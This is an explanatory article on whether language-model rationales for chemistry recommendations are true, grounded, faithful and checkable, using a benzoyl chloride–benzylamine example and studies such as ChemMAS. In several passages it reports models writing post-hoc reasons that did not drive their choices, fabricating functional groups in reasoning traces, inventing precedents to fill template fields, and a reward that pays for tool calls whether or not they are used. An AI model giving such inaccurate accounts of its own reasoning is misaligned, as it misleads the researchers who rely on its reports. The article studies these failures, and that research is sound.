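# Faithfulness and verifiability of language-model rationales for scientific recommendations

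## What a rationale is and what can be asked of it

Language models now recommend reaction conditions, synthetic routes, protocol changes and analyses to researchers. They also give a rationale, which is the text offered as reasons for the recommendation. Researchers have to decide how much the rationale should add to their confidence in the recommendation. The answer depends on which property of the rationale they are considering, because a rationale can be true without describing how the model reached its recommendation, and it can be convincing even if it is false and doesn't describe that process.

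For example, a chemist might ask a model how to join benzoyl chloride and benzylamine. The model recommends stirring them in dichloromethane, a common solvent, and adding triethylamine because the reaction releases hydrogen chloride (HCl), which a base must capture.

Benzoyl chloride contains an acyl chloride, –C(=O)Cl, and benzylamine contains an amine, –NH₂. Each is a functional group, a small set of atoms that reacts in much the same way in any molecule. The amine's nitrogen attacks the carbon of the acyl chloride, the chloride leaves, and the product is an amide, N-benzylbenzamide. Chemists often give such molecules to a model in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of text. Fisher Scientific's catalogue entry *CAS RN 1485-70-7* lists the product as `O=C(NCC1=CC=CC=C1)C1=CC=CC=C1`. Letters stand for atoms, equals signs for double bonds, and parentheses for branches.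 A repeated digit closes a ring, and most hydrogens are left out. Benzoyl chloride is `O=C(Cl)C1=CC=CC=C1`. The two starting materials add up to C₁₄H₁₄ClNO and the product is C₁₄H₁₃NO, so one hydrogen and one chlorine are left over.

A model may write its answer in one pass or work inside a larger system. *From What to Why* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, ChemMAS, which recommends catalysts, solvents and reagents. It consists of agents, meaning language models that call tools and act on the results over several steps. One agent reads the SMILES strings, tags the functional groups, balances the equation and infers the by-product. The next step is retrieval, in which the system searches outside records, here past reactions, and passes what it finds to the agents. Four further agents compare candidate conditions in pairs, run checks such as whether a base is present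 to capture HCl, and vote. Yang and colleagues graded the resulting rationales with a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output.

Many models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the final answer. *ChemVLR* (2026), a paper on models that read chemical images, reproduces one in which the model predicts that triethylamine will remove a proton from a chlorinated ring, eliminating HCl and forming a double bond. The rationale a user sees may be the trace itself, a summary of it, or a separate text.

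Published procedures support the triethylamine recommendation. ChemSpider SyntheticPages' *Amidation of benzoyl chloride with morpholine* (2013) gives a procedure with the same acyl chloride, base and solvent but a different amine, in 95% yield. *Sucrose and KF quenching system for solution phase parallel synthesis* reports reactions of benzylamine with several acid chlorides and triethylamine, with yields up to 99%, though in another solvent. *Development of First-in-Class Dual Sirt2/HDAC6 Inhibitors as Molecular Tools* reports an 86% yield for benzoyl chloride and a close relative of benzylamine in dichloromethane, but with diisopropylethylamine (DIPEA) as the base.

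The reason is also correct, up to a point. The University of Saskatchewan's textbook section *Reactions with Acid Halide Electrophiles* explains that the amine is itself a base. For every molecule of amine that forms the amide, the acid released consumes another, so equal amounts of the two reactants can give at most a 50% yield. The remedy is to add either a second equivalent of the amine or a bulky tertiary amine, most commonly DIPEA. The model's reason therefore explains why the reaction needs a base, but not why that base should be triethylamine. Bases that all trap HCl can give different yields. In *5-Chloroisoxazoles*, which concerns a much more fragile acyl chloride, two equivalents of the reacting amine gave 70% of the amide, while adding 2,6-lutidine or 2-picoline as the base gave 89–90% and tertiary amines did less well.

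### Six properties that come apart

| Term | Meaning | In the triethylamine case |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Convinces a reader, whether or not it is true or faithful | A chemist recognises the HCl argument from training |
| True | Agrees with the facts | The leftover atoms are one H and one Cl |
| Grounded | Rests on, and changes with, identifiable evidence outside the model's text | With benzoic anhydride in place of benzoyl chloride, the by-product is benzoic acid and the HCl claim has to go |
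| Faithful | Reports what actually produced the recommendation | The model picked a base because it had inferred that HCl would form |
| Verifiable | Someone other than the model can check it at acceptable cost | Counting atoms takes a minute |
| Falsifiable | Names an observation that would count against it | Not as written; it would be if the model added the 50% ceiling |

The distinction between plausible and faithful interpretations, as later work uses it, comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The terms are older (they trace "faithful" in this sense to 1985), but Jacovi and Goldberg found that many researchers conflated the two or never said which one they were measuring. They illustrate the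 danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation, and takes it for the model's actual grounds. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), defines plausibility as persuasiveness regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful.

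A third property is usefulness, which Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls utility and lists beside the other two. An explanation has utility if it helps its user reach a goal. A hypothetical example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows why utility cannot stand in for faithfulness. In it, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the system, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how it decides.

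A rationale can be true but unfaithful. Suppose the model recommends triethylamine because that base appears most often alongside acyl chlorides and amines in its training text, and then writes the sentence about HCl because chemists write such sentences. The sentence is correct, and the reason it gives may even be why chemists have reported using triethylamine so often, but that reason did not produce this recommendation. The model would probably recommend triethylamine again, and give the same rationale, for an unusual substrate with which it works poorly.

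A faithful rationale can also report a mistake. Suppose the model misreads benzoyl chloride as benzyl chloride, which has no C=O group. It then predicts a different reaction and recommends triethylamine because that reaction also releases HCl. If the rationale reports all this, it is faithful but its chemistry is wrong, although the base is still a good choice. Working systems do make errors of this kind. ChemMAS inferred the by-product correctly for 90.2% of reactions, so for roughly one in ten, a rationale that faithfully reported the inference would contain an error. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out using human-provided correct answers in tests of faithfulness because wrong predictions need faithful explanations as much as right ones do.

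A plausible rationale can also be false in a way that is harder to notice. *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* (2025) presents a model that recommends reagents for joining an acid and an amine next to a chiral centre. When prompted for cost-efficient reagents, the model recommended EDCI and HOBt. When prompted for the highest purity at any cost, it recommended HATU, with the rationale that HATU helps form "an active O-acylisourea intermediate". Carbodiimides such as EDCI form that intermediate, whereas HATU forms a related, charged species, an O-acylisouronium ion. Many readers would miss the error, and the recommendation is still reasonable because HATU is a standard reagent for the job.

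Some rationales leave a checker very little to test. In *Atom-anchored LLMs speak Chemistry* (2025), which uses language models to plan syntheses backwards from the target, one rationale calls an acyl chloride precursor "highly reliable and efficient" for making an amide. That is fair as general chemistry, but the rationale gives no yield, no competing route and no condition under which the step would fail, so a poor result would hardly contradict it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly requires that a check be able to refute an explanation of a model. It cites a 2018 finding that some explanation methods produce the same output even after researchers randomise the model's weights, which means their output explains nothing about the model. A written rationale has the same flaw if it would read the same whichever base the model had recommended for a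 reaction.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any explanation simplifies what it explains, so a critic can nearly always find an input for which it is inaccurate. They ask instead whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or range of inputs. The triethylamine case shows how a rationale might be partly faithful. The inference about HCl could have led the model to include a base, while the frequency of triethylamine could have led it to choose that one.

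### Grounded and post-hoc rationales

A post-hoc rationale is a set of reasons that a model composes to fit a recommendation already settled on other grounds. For example, a model told that the base is potassium carbonate can write a fluent paragraph justifying it, and it can do the same for triethylamine. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems built this way, in which a separate component learns from human-written explanations to produce text for another model's decisions, a design that does not guarantee faithfulness.

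People also do this, as in experiments cited in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026), where participants gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly altered. Wang writes about models that predict and explain human decisions, and warns that successful prediction followed by a persuasive narrative can look exactly like explanation.

A grounded recommendation depends at least partly on the evidence. If the reactants change so that no acid forms, the model should no longer call for a base to capture acid. If the retrieved precedents had all failed with triethylamine, it should recommend something else. Being grounded is not quite the opposite of being written to fit a settled answer, because the first concerns what a claim or conclusion rests on and the second concerns where the reasons came from. A rationale written to fit a settled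 answer may still contain well-grounded claims. For example, the atom count supports the HCl claim regardless of how the model came to write it. In that case, the step from the claim to the recommendation lacks grounding.

ChemMAS shows how evidence for one of these properties can be mistaken for evidence of another. The model judge gave its rationales 92.8 on whether they support question-and-answer pairs drawn from experts, against 62.5 to 77.2 for general-purpose models. Yang and colleagues conclude that the system writes scientifically sound explanations and not merely plausible text. The score is reasonable evidence that the rationales agree with what experts believe, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness, because the test doesn't examine how the system reached its choice. Another result is closer to a test of faithfulness. When Yang and colleagues removed the inferred by-product from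 the agents' shared memory, the structural similarity between the system's first choice of main reagent and the recorded one fell from 88.3% to 74.5%. So information about by-products influences the system's recommendations, at least on average. The result doesn't show whether that information drove the choice in any single case, particularly where several agents vote and any one of them may have been outvoted.

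The order of writing does not settle whether the stated reasons produced the answer, because a model can select triethylamine early and then write a trace that leads to it. Wang cites recent evidence that reasoning models sometimes settle on an answer before writing much of the reasoning that follows. Removing or changing that reasoning then leaves the answer the same. Before such traces were common, Jacovi and Goldberg made the more general point that calling a design interpretable by construction is only a claim until someone tests it. Attention weights, which show how strongly a model links one word to another, were thought to be interpretable in this way until several studies cast doubt on the idea.

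Reasons written after a recommendation may still be correct and easy to check. A chemist can count the atoms in the HCl claim just as easily whether the model wrote it before or after the recommendation. Such reasons may also be faithful if the model has some access to what led to its recommendation, but their wording alone cannot show that they are.

### A faithful explanation of a reliable model

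Even if a model's recommendations work and its rationales faithfully report what it relied on, we cannot conclude that the rationales reveal how the reaction works. Oh and Jin (2026) argue this in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, and add that no improvement in reliability or faithfulness would justify the conclusion. They discuss methods that explain trained predictors, such as maps of which pixels mattered, but their argument applies equally to a written rationale that a reader takes as a description of the model.

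They write the phenomenon as a function *f*, the model as *h\**, and the explanation as *g\** = *E*(*h\**), where *E* is the method that extracts an explanation from the model. The chain is

*f* ← *h\** ← *g\**

with each arrow running from an approximation to the thing it approximates. To assess reliability, a researcher compares the model's outputs with the phenomenon's outcomes. To assess faithfulness, the researcher compares the explanation with the model. Neither comparison takes in the internal organisation of *f*, its causes and mechanisms, so no way of combining the two results can deliver a verdict on that organisation.

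The argument uses three cases, the first of which is real. Researchers trained networks to detect a viral lung infection from chest X-rays, and explanation maps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on laterality markers, the labels that tell left from right. The researchers confirmed this by swapping the markers between images of infected and healthy patients, which changed the networks' output much more than swapping randomly chosen patches of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanation was faithful, but recognizing that the marker was spurious required knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from.

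In the second case, the spurious feature tracks the disease in every population anyone can test. Suppose that feature is the way patients lie for the image. A model that uses posture and a model that uses pathology then make the same predictions and perform equally well in validation, and collecting more patients of the same sort won't distinguish them. Only a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would. Someone has to produce that case deliberately or know where to look for it, and both require prior knowledge of the disease.

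The third case has no spurious feature. Two models match the phenomenon on every possible input, one through the same internal structure as the phenomenon and the other through a different one. Both are perfectly reliable, and both can have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who uses the first model and reads its explanation as an account of nature believes something true, but only by luck, since a colleague with the second model has the same grounds for a false belief. Oh and Jin accept that building known causes into the model from the start can work, but the causal knowledge then comes from the modeller.

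In the triethylamine example, one model might predict the by-products and add a base to capture the acid, while another might have learned only that acyl chlorides and amines go with tertiary amines. Even if the two agree on every recorded reaction, a faithful rationale from the second would amount to "there is an acyl chloride, so add triethylamine". That doesn't explain what the base does. The base may capture acid, but some bases, such as pyridine, can also speed up such reactions by attacking the acyl chloride to form a more reactive intermediate.

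Oh and Jin would still allow a how-possibly claim, which offers a candidate account of how the phenomenon might work, but not a how-actually claim about how it does work. Even the candidate account needs outside support from established theory, evidence from systems whose structure is already known, or an intervention on the phenomenon itself. Success on unfamiliar reactions may make a shared mechanism more likely, but estimating how much requires knowing how often accurate models work the way their targets do, which also has to be learned from outside the chain. Textbooks already provide the support for the HCl rationale, but there may be none for a rationale that proposes a new mechanism, however good the model's record.

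### The questions, in order

A group given a recommendation and a rationale can address the questions in roughly this order and leave the laboratory work for last.

1. What separate claims does the rationale contain, and which of them can someone check? The example has at least two, that HCl forms and that a base must capture it, plus an unstated one, that triethylamine is the right base.
2. Are the stated facts correct for this molecule or this protocol?
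3. Did the stated reasons drive the recommendation? Researchers disagree about how much this matters once others can check the claims themselves.
4. If the rationale cites sources, do the cited passages support the claims, and did the model rely on them?
5. Does the conclusion follow the data, so that it changes when someone removes or reverses them?
6. What can an expert reader establish that the earlier checks could not?
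7. Which observation would refute the rationale, and can the group afford to look for it? In the example, a run without added base is the natural place to start.

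## What to require in a rationale: parts that can be checked

A chemist who receives a paragraph about triethylamine has to take it apart before checking any of it. A laboratory can make the system do that work, by requiring each claim in its own place and in a form that a person or a program can test. ChemMAS is a good case to study, because Yang and colleagues define what a rationale has to contain and call the ones their system writes falsifiable. Their definition has four parts, which the triethylamine example would fill like this:

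- **Domain reasoning** is the chemistry behind the condition. The amine attacks the acyl chloride, an amide forms and HCl comes off.
- **Hard checks** are rules that a condition passes or fails. The atoms balance once HCl is counted, and the mixture contains a base to capture it.
- **Aligned evidence** consists of past records close enough to this reaction to bear on it. The morpholine procedure has the same acyl chloride, base and solvent.
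- **The derivation** connects all this to the recommendation. HCl would tie up the benzylamine, so the mixture needs another base, and triethylamine has worked in a close precedent.

A rationale is valid only if the hard checks pass and the evidence's alignment with the reaction exceeds a set threshold. This is better than asking for "an explanation" because a reader can reject one part and keep the others. But validity can show only that a recommendation is defensible, not why the system chose it over the alternatives. If DIPEA replaces triethylamine, for example, the reasoning still holds, the checks still pass, and the 86% yield with DIPEA on a close relative of benzylamine serves as the precedent. A second equivalent of benzylamine would probably qualify too.

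### From two starting materials to fifty candidates

The first agent receives only the reactants and the product. It tags the functional groups, infers the by-product, and searches a chemical knowledge base for the likely reaction type, here amide formation. It stores the results in a shared memory, where later agents get their search terms, so an early error spreads. If the first agent misses the C=O group of benzoyl chloride, every later search starts from the wrong keywords.

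The system then recalls conditions from past reactions that are of the same type, have similar reactants or have similar products. It also creates new candidates by replacing one or two components of a recalled condition with alternatives that are common in such reactions. It discards duplicates and infeasible combinations, then keeps at most 5,000 candidates. Some of these may be combinations that nobody has reported, which a chemist would want to know before reading that "precedents" support them.

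A knockout tournament reduces the 5,000 candidates to 50. The system pairs candidates at random, agents pick a winner from each pair, and the winners go into the next draw. Yang and colleagues prefer this to scoring every candidate because absolute scores are hard to calibrate across very different conditions. Each match removes one candidate, so the tournament takes about 4,950 matches. Even with perfect judges, a knockout can eliminate the second-best candidate in the first round. The agents also give reasons only for the pairs they judge, so they may explain why triethylamine beat potassium carbonate, for example, without ever comparing triethylamine with DIPEA.

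Four agents judge each match. One considers the whole condition, and the others concentrate on the catalyst, the solvent and the reagents. Each searches the knowledge base, writes an assessment, reads summaries of what the others wrote, searches again if it is unsure, and votes. For candidates **a** and **b**, the winner is

win(**a**, **b**) = argmax over **o** ∈ {**a**, **b**} of Σⱼ 1[dⱼ = **o**]

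where dⱼ is the vote of agent j and 1[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true. In other words, the candidate with more votes wins. If the vote splits two against two, the system adds up the agents' stated confidences. The solvent agent may vote for a candidate because of its dichloromethane and the reagent agent because of its base, in which case no single reason produced the result. A rationale assembled afterwards has to choose among the reasons or blend them.

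The prompt for these agents contains a sample answer that compares two ways of replacing the fluorine on a nitro-substituted ring with a methoxy group. It describes sodium methoxide in methanol as the standard choice, and potassium carbonate in DMSO with some methanol as feasible but slower. A chemist could test "slower" by running both reactions and taking samples, although the answer gives no rate. "Standard choice" is a claim about what other chemists do. The output format has fields for the better option, an evaluation of each option and a short rationale. It has none for an observation that would count against the verdict, so the system doesn't have to state how a chemist could refute its claims.

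### What the similarity scores measure

Yang and colleagues score a recommendation by comparing each proposed molecule with the one on record. They use fingerprints, which describe a molecule as a list of features that are either present or absent. For fingerprints A and B, the Tanimoto similarity is

T(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of features the molecules share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If one molecule has 20 features, the other has 25 and they share 15, the similarity is 15/30, or 0.5. The reported score averages three kinds of fingerprint. Top-1 similarity uses the system's first choice, and top-5 similarity uses the closest match among its first five.

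| Top-1 score | ChemMAS | Best other system | ChemMAS without functional groups | ChemMAS without multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | 78.1 | 63.4 | 66.7 | 62.4 |
| Main solvent | 85.4 | 73.7 | 65.9 | 70.5 |
| Second solvent | 76.3 | 65.9 | 63.1 | 62.5 |
| Main reagent | 88.3 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 69.1 |
| Second reagent | 73.6 | 68.4 | 60.7 | 61.3 |

The best systems in the table other than ChemMAS are all general-purpose models from 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro for catalysts. They ranked the same pool of 5,000 candidates that ChemMAS had retrieved. When prompted with only the reactants and product, such models got about 5% of first choices right. The table therefore compares how well systems rank candidates from a pool that already contains good ones.

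An average similarity of 78.1 could mean that 78% of the catalysts matched exactly and the rest didn't match at all, or that none matched exactly. An earlier version of the paper labelled the same figures accuracy, which suggests the first reading, but the later version defines them as similarity.

ChemMAS scored 62.1 on a public set of 90 questions covering ten reaction types, against 45.6 for the next best system. The lead is large, but the set has only 30 questions for each kind of condition, so one answer can move a system's catalyst score by more than three points.

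The figures in the table come from a private dataset of 544,591 reactions, which Yang and colleagues obtained from an unnamed research institution, so outsiders can't rerun the test. Wang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Interpretable Reaction Condition Predictions with Open Reaction Condition Datasets*, built a public dataset from US patents, USPTO-Condition, with 680,741 reactions and the same five kinds of condition. Its training portion also contains exactly 544,591 reactions, according to Sathyanarayana, Pappala and Warrier (2026), in *HiRes*. Yang and colleagues describe their data only as similar in nature to USPTO-Condition. The matching number does not prove that the two sets of reactions are the same, but if they are, the general-purpose models may have been trained on some of the answers.

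Scores from different papers are hard to compare. In the USPTO-Condition test set, 87.0% of the catalyst entries are blank, so a program that always answers "none" gets that score. Sathyanarayana and colleagues report that their system scores 92.9% on catalysts across all reactions, but 60.4% on the reactions that have one. *Text-Augmented Multimodal LLMs for Chemical Reaction Condition Recommendation* (2024) reports catalyst scores of 92.8% for its model, MM-RCR, and 91.6% for an older one, RCR. When Yang and colleagues retrained both models, MM-RCR scored 43.4% and RCR scored 40.3%. Differences in the data and the treatment of blanks probably explain much of that gap.

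These scores don't measure yield. A record shows that somebody used a condition, but other conditions would often have worked as well. Sathyanarayana and colleagues found 19,748 groups of duplicate reactions in the training data with more than one valid set of conditions. If the record for the benzylamine reaction lists DIPEA, a system that recommends triethylamine loses points for a good answer. A reagent with a similar structure can also be a bad substitute. Diethylamine differs from triethylamine by one ethyl group, but it has a hydrogen on its nitrogen, so it would itself react with benzoyl chloride and give the wrong amide.

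### What we know about the rationales themselves

Yang and colleagues also evaluate the reasons in three ways. They first check the intermediate facts, such as the by-product, and the system gets 90 to 96% of them right. This is the most useful of the three results for a laboratory, because each fact has an answer that does not depend on how the system words it. But if a rationale relied on three facts, each with a 93% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, all three would be right only about 80% of the time.

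The second result, the model judge's score of 92.8, measures agreement with experts, not faithfulness. A model judge may also miss the same errors as the model it grades.

The remaining measure is BLEU-4, which compares the wording of a text with that of a reference:

BLEU-4 = b · (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the text that also appear in the reference, and b lowers the score of texts that are too short. ChemMAS scored 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the reference is "Triethylamine captures the HCl that the reaction releases." Changing "HCl" to "water" makes the sentence false, but 7 of 8 single words still match, as do 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 1 of 5 sequences of four, so it scores 0.50. "A base must neutralise the acid that forms" is true but scores 0, because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. The 0.26 therefore measures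 how closely ChemMAS's phrasing matches the reference, and is very little evidence about whether its chemistry is right.

Yang and colleagues do not report several results that would bear more directly on the formal definition. They publish their learning rates, sampling temperature and prompts, but no value for the evidence threshold. They also do not report what share of the rationales meet the validity condition, so a reader cannot tell whether the definition excludes many rationales or few. They report no test that changes one stated reason to see whether the recommendation changes too, and no laboratory run of a recommended condition.

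They do report ablations, experiments that remove a component and measure how much performance drops. The last two columns of the table show two of them. Removing the functional groups from the shared memory lowers the score on the main reagent by 24 points. Removing multi-step reasoning lowers the score on catalysts by 16 points and puts the system below the best general-purpose model for four of the five kinds of condition. These substantial drops are strong evidence that the pipeline contributes to performance. However, removing multi-step reasoning also removes the agents' tool calls, so the drop may come from missing evidence as much as from missing reasoning.

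These averages, like the earlier one for the by-product, don't show why the agents chose triethylamine in the benzylamine case. Information about the by-product might help mainly by steering the search toward good precedents. The agents might then vote for triethylamine because the precedents used it, even though the rationale gives HCl capture as the reason. The ablation would look the same if they chose it to capture HCl. To find out which explanation is right for this reaction, someone would have to change the by-product in the memory, hold the precedents fixed and see whether the agents still choose a base.

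The training gives the system little incentive to keep its reasons and its choices together. ChemMAS first learns from worked examples that contain tool calls and a critique of both options. It then practises by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. The reward is

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct verdict, with calls to both the search and the memory tool | 1.1 |
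| Correct verdict, without both calls | 1 |
| Wrong verdict in the right format | 0 |
| Wrong format | −1 |

The model receives the 0.1 bonus if the calls appear in its output, regardless of what they return or whether it uses the results. A correct verdict earns the same reward whether the reason given is sound or invented, while a careful argument for a wrong verdict earns nothing. Because this kind of reward cannot favour an honest trace over a convenient one, any honesty in the reasons must have another source.

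### A template for a laboratory

The simplest improvement is to attach a value that a program can read to every factual claim. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to States*, test models this way on 5,620 chemistry problems. They had a language model collect the steps that recur in freely written reasoning, and chemists then removed the steps that no fixed rule could check. What remains is a template in which each step has a name, a brief reason and a structured output. For the running example, one step could read:

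*By-product.* The chloride leaves along with a hydrogen from the amine. Structured output: `Cl`

In SMILES, `Cl` on its own stands for HCl. A program can add it to the product and confirm that the total matches the starting materials, without having to interpret the sentence. The template makes the claims testable, but the program in the tests by Guo and colleagues doesn't check the prose around them.

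Guo and colleagues score the final answer, the format and the content of the steps separately, and their results show why a laboratory needs all three scores. The eight models they tested passed at least 97% of the format checks on average in every family of tasks. But in reaction prediction, only 38.6% of the traces passed every content check that a program can run without a reference, such as whether a structure is possible or the atoms balance, and only 22.6% agreed with the reference at every step. Qwen3.5 Plus predicted the right product of one reaction but named the wrong reaction type in its steps.

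The gap was widest when models ranked reaction conditions, where 99.4% of the traces were formally valid but 11.6% agreed with the reference. The 11.6% probably understates how well the models reasoned about chemistry. A single mismatch fails the whole trace, and two language models wrote the candidate references after seeing the correct answer, so another sound route to that answer could count as a failure. Guo and colleagues describe the figure as agreement with the benchmark, not proof of a bad rationale. Still, a laboratory that checked only whether the form was complete would have accepted nearly every trace.

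Asking a model to use a template can change its recommendation as well as its rationale. When Guo and colleagues replaced a direct question with the template for one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, its average success at improving molecules rose from 15.9% to 31.5%, but its errors in counting rings grew slightly. A group that adopts a template should therefore measure the system's accuracy again with it.

For evidence, the template should require an explanation of how each precedent affected the choice. In the strongest version of the system by Sathyanarayana and colleagues, the 31 most similar past reactions vote on the conditions. This version picks the recorded solvent 53.4% of the time and the recorded main reagent 53.0% of the time, slightly ahead of the earlier systems they compare. A chemist can look up the same reactions and see what conditions were used, but a learned measure of similarity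 selects those reactions, and a list of them won't mention HCl.

Another version averages the vote of ten neighbours with the output of a neural network:

p(y) = 0.5 · p_network(y) + 0.5 · p_neighbours(y)

where y is a possible condition. Suppose the neighbours give triethylamine 0.6 and DIPEA 0.4, while the network gives them 0.2 and 0.7. The averages are 0.40 and 0.55, so the system recommends DIPEA and shows the chemist a list of precedents that mostly used triethylamine. The averaging does improve accuracy, by about one percentage point for solvents and reagents. But a chemist who sees only the precedents would misunderstand the recommendation, and reporting both sets of numbers would prevent that.

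The following template combines the four parts from ChemMAS with these additions.

| Field | What the system must supply | In the triethylamine case |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Every component, with amounts | One equivalent each of benzoyl chloride and benzylamine, 1.2 of triethylamine, in dichloromethane |
| Input as read | The structures and groups it worked from | `O=C(Cl)C1=CC=CC=C1`, acyl chloride; `NCC1=CC=CC=C1`, amine |
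| Facts | One claim per line, with a brief reason and a value a program can read | By-product: `Cl` |
| Hard checks | Each rule, the tool that ran it and the result | Atoms balance: pass. At least one equivalent of base for the HCl: pass |
| Evidence | Each record, what matches, what differs, and how it entered the choice | Morpholine procedure, 95% yield: same acyl chloride, base and solvent, different amine; retrieved before the choice |
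| Derivation | The fact or record behind each component | HCl explains the need for a base. The precedent supports triethylamine and dichloromethane |
| Closest alternative | What else would work, and why it lost | DIPEA, 86% yield with a similar amine; no chemical reason to prefer either |
| Refuting observation | A result, with a number, that would count against a named claim | A yield well above 50% with no added base would count against the need for one |

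The derivation field is the most useful for exposing a weak rationale, because the system has to name the support for each component. Here, the only support for choosing triethylamine is a single precedent that used a different amine. For a change to a biological protocol, the facts would be quantities such as volumes, temperatures and concentrations, and the group would have to write its own rules. Guo and colleagues cover only flat molecular structures and reactions, and say that planning laboratory procedures would need new definitions of what to check.

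The laboratory should also accept "none found" in any field of the form. Models readily fill in fields even when they have nothing correct to enter, so rejecting that answer is likely to produce invented precedents.

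## Checking the stated facts against the molecule or the protocol

A filled-in template lists its facts one per line, and a program can check many of them in less than a second. A rationale in ordinary prose takes more preparation. In both cases, evaluators separate the claims, sort them by what could confirm or refute them, and start with the easiest checks that give a definite answer.

### Splitting and sorting the claims

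Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, set three standards for splitting a text into claims. The text must imply every claim, the claims together must cover everything checkable in the text, and each claim must include enough context to make sense alone. They don't require the smallest possible claims, because a reader could keep splitting a statement about a Californian law until they reached "California exists".

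Coverage failures are the hardest to notice. If a program extracts five true claims from a rationale but misses a sixth that is false, the rationale appears to pass completely.

Metropolitansky and Larson check each claim twice, once as extracted and once with its full context restored, because missing context matters when it would change the verdict. Plenty of evidence, including the morpholine procedure, supports the claim that tertiary amines are good bases for making amides from acyl chlorides. But the evidence contradicts that claim when the reaction uses the fragile isoxazole acyl chloride mentioned earlier. A checker who left the substrate out of the claim would accept a reason that is false for that reaction.

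Their own extractor sets aside any sentence that remains ambiguous in context, such as "It also stabilises the intermediate" when "it" could mean the base or the solvent. A laboratory should record these sentences as unchecked, because dropping them makes a vague rationale look better than a precise one.

The remaining claims fall into groups according to what can decide them.

| What decides the claim | Example | Rough cost | What a pass leaves open |
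|---|---|---|---|
| Structure matching | Benzoyl chloride contains an acyl chloride | Under a second | Whether that group reacts |
| Arithmetic | 1.2 equivalents of triethylamine are enough for the HCl | Seconds | Whether the equation is the right one |
| Simulation | The robot can add the base to all 96 wells | Minutes to hours | Whether the mixture reacts as intended |
| Literature | Triethylamine has worked with close relatives | Minutes to hours | Whether it works here |
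| Only an experiment | Without added base, the yield stays below 50% | Hours to days | Whether the result holds for other substrates |

Structure matching usually relies on SMARTS, a notation for fragments of molecules, and RDKit, a free toolkit that searches for them. The pattern `C(=O)Cl` matches benzoyl chloride but not benzyl chloride, so it would show when a model had confused the two. It also matches chloroformates, which have an extra oxygen and give a different product with an amine, so someone who knows the chemistry has to write the patterns.

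Checking the by-product before running a trial reaction saves time because the check is much faster. Suppose the check takes one minute and catches an error in 10% of rationales, while the reaction takes eight hours. If those rationales are sent back without a trial, checking first takes an average of 1 + 0.9 × 480 = 433 minutes per rationale. Running the reaction first takes at least 480 minutes, so checking first saves an average of at least 47 minutes.

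### Fabricated groups behind correct answers

In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied structure matching to the reasoning traces of four open models. Chem-R, ChemDFM-R and ether-0 specialise in chemistry, and the fourth is a small general reasoning model from DeepSeek. Each model answered 16,107 prompts across twelve tasks, including writing a molecule from a description, describing a molecule, and proposing starting materials for a product.

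The claim extractor follows fixed rules and uses no language model:

1. A library of chemical terms and their synonyms picks out the functional groups, ring systems and classes of molecule that the trace names.
2. When the task is to write a molecule from a description, the rules drop groups named only as precursors. "The amide comes from benzoic acid" does not claim that the product contains an acid.
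3. RDKit searches the relevant structures for each remaining group.
4. A claim counts as fabricated only if the group is absent from the input, from the model's own answer and, where the task has one, from the reference answer.

The last rule is lenient because it counts claims as supported if they accurately describe the molecule the model wrote, even if that molecule is wrong. The claims that still count as unsupported are hard to excuse. In one trace, for example, Chem-R wrote about nitrogen atoms and then gave the correct molecule, which has none.

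For each trace, Li and colleagues calculate the unsupported share of the claims, u, and a fabrication score, ER (short for extrinsic reasoning fabrication):

u = 1 − (supported claims / all claims)

ER = min(100, k · u)

Here k is 75 when the model writes a molecule from a description and 60 in the other tasks. Suppose a model has to write N-benzylbenzamide from a description and names seven groups in its trace. Six are in the molecule, but the seventh, a carboxylic acid, is not. Then u = 1/7 = 0.143 and ER = 75 × 0.143 = 10.7. ER is not a percentage, and it depends on how much else the trace contains. If the model had named seven more groups correctly, ER would fall to 5.4 even though the trace would still contain the false claim. A laboratory that uses such a score should therefore also report the claims that failed.

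Chem-R wrote the exact molecule for 41% of the 3,300 descriptions, and 35% of its traces contained at least one fabricated group. The top row of this table comes from Li and colleagues, and the bottom row follows by subtraction.

| Chem-R, molecule from description | No fabrication found | At least one fabricated group |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct | 28% | 13% |
| Wrong | 37% | 22% |

About 31% of the exactly correct answers came with a fabrication. The fabrication score was almost uncorrelated with correctness (absolute coefficient below 0.02), averaging 6.4 for correct answers and 6.8 for wrong ones. The rounded shares in the table imply that Chem-R was right 43% of the time when its trace had no fabrications and 37% when it did. An invented group therefore gives a chemist good reason to distrust the explanation, but very little information about whether the molecule is right.

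Even the best of the four models fabricated about 14% of the groups it named. Li and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers disagreed. Disagreement varied little between models whose hallucination scores differed several-fold, so it was not an easy warning sign. The model that wrote the longest traces also fabricated the most.

### What the models relied on

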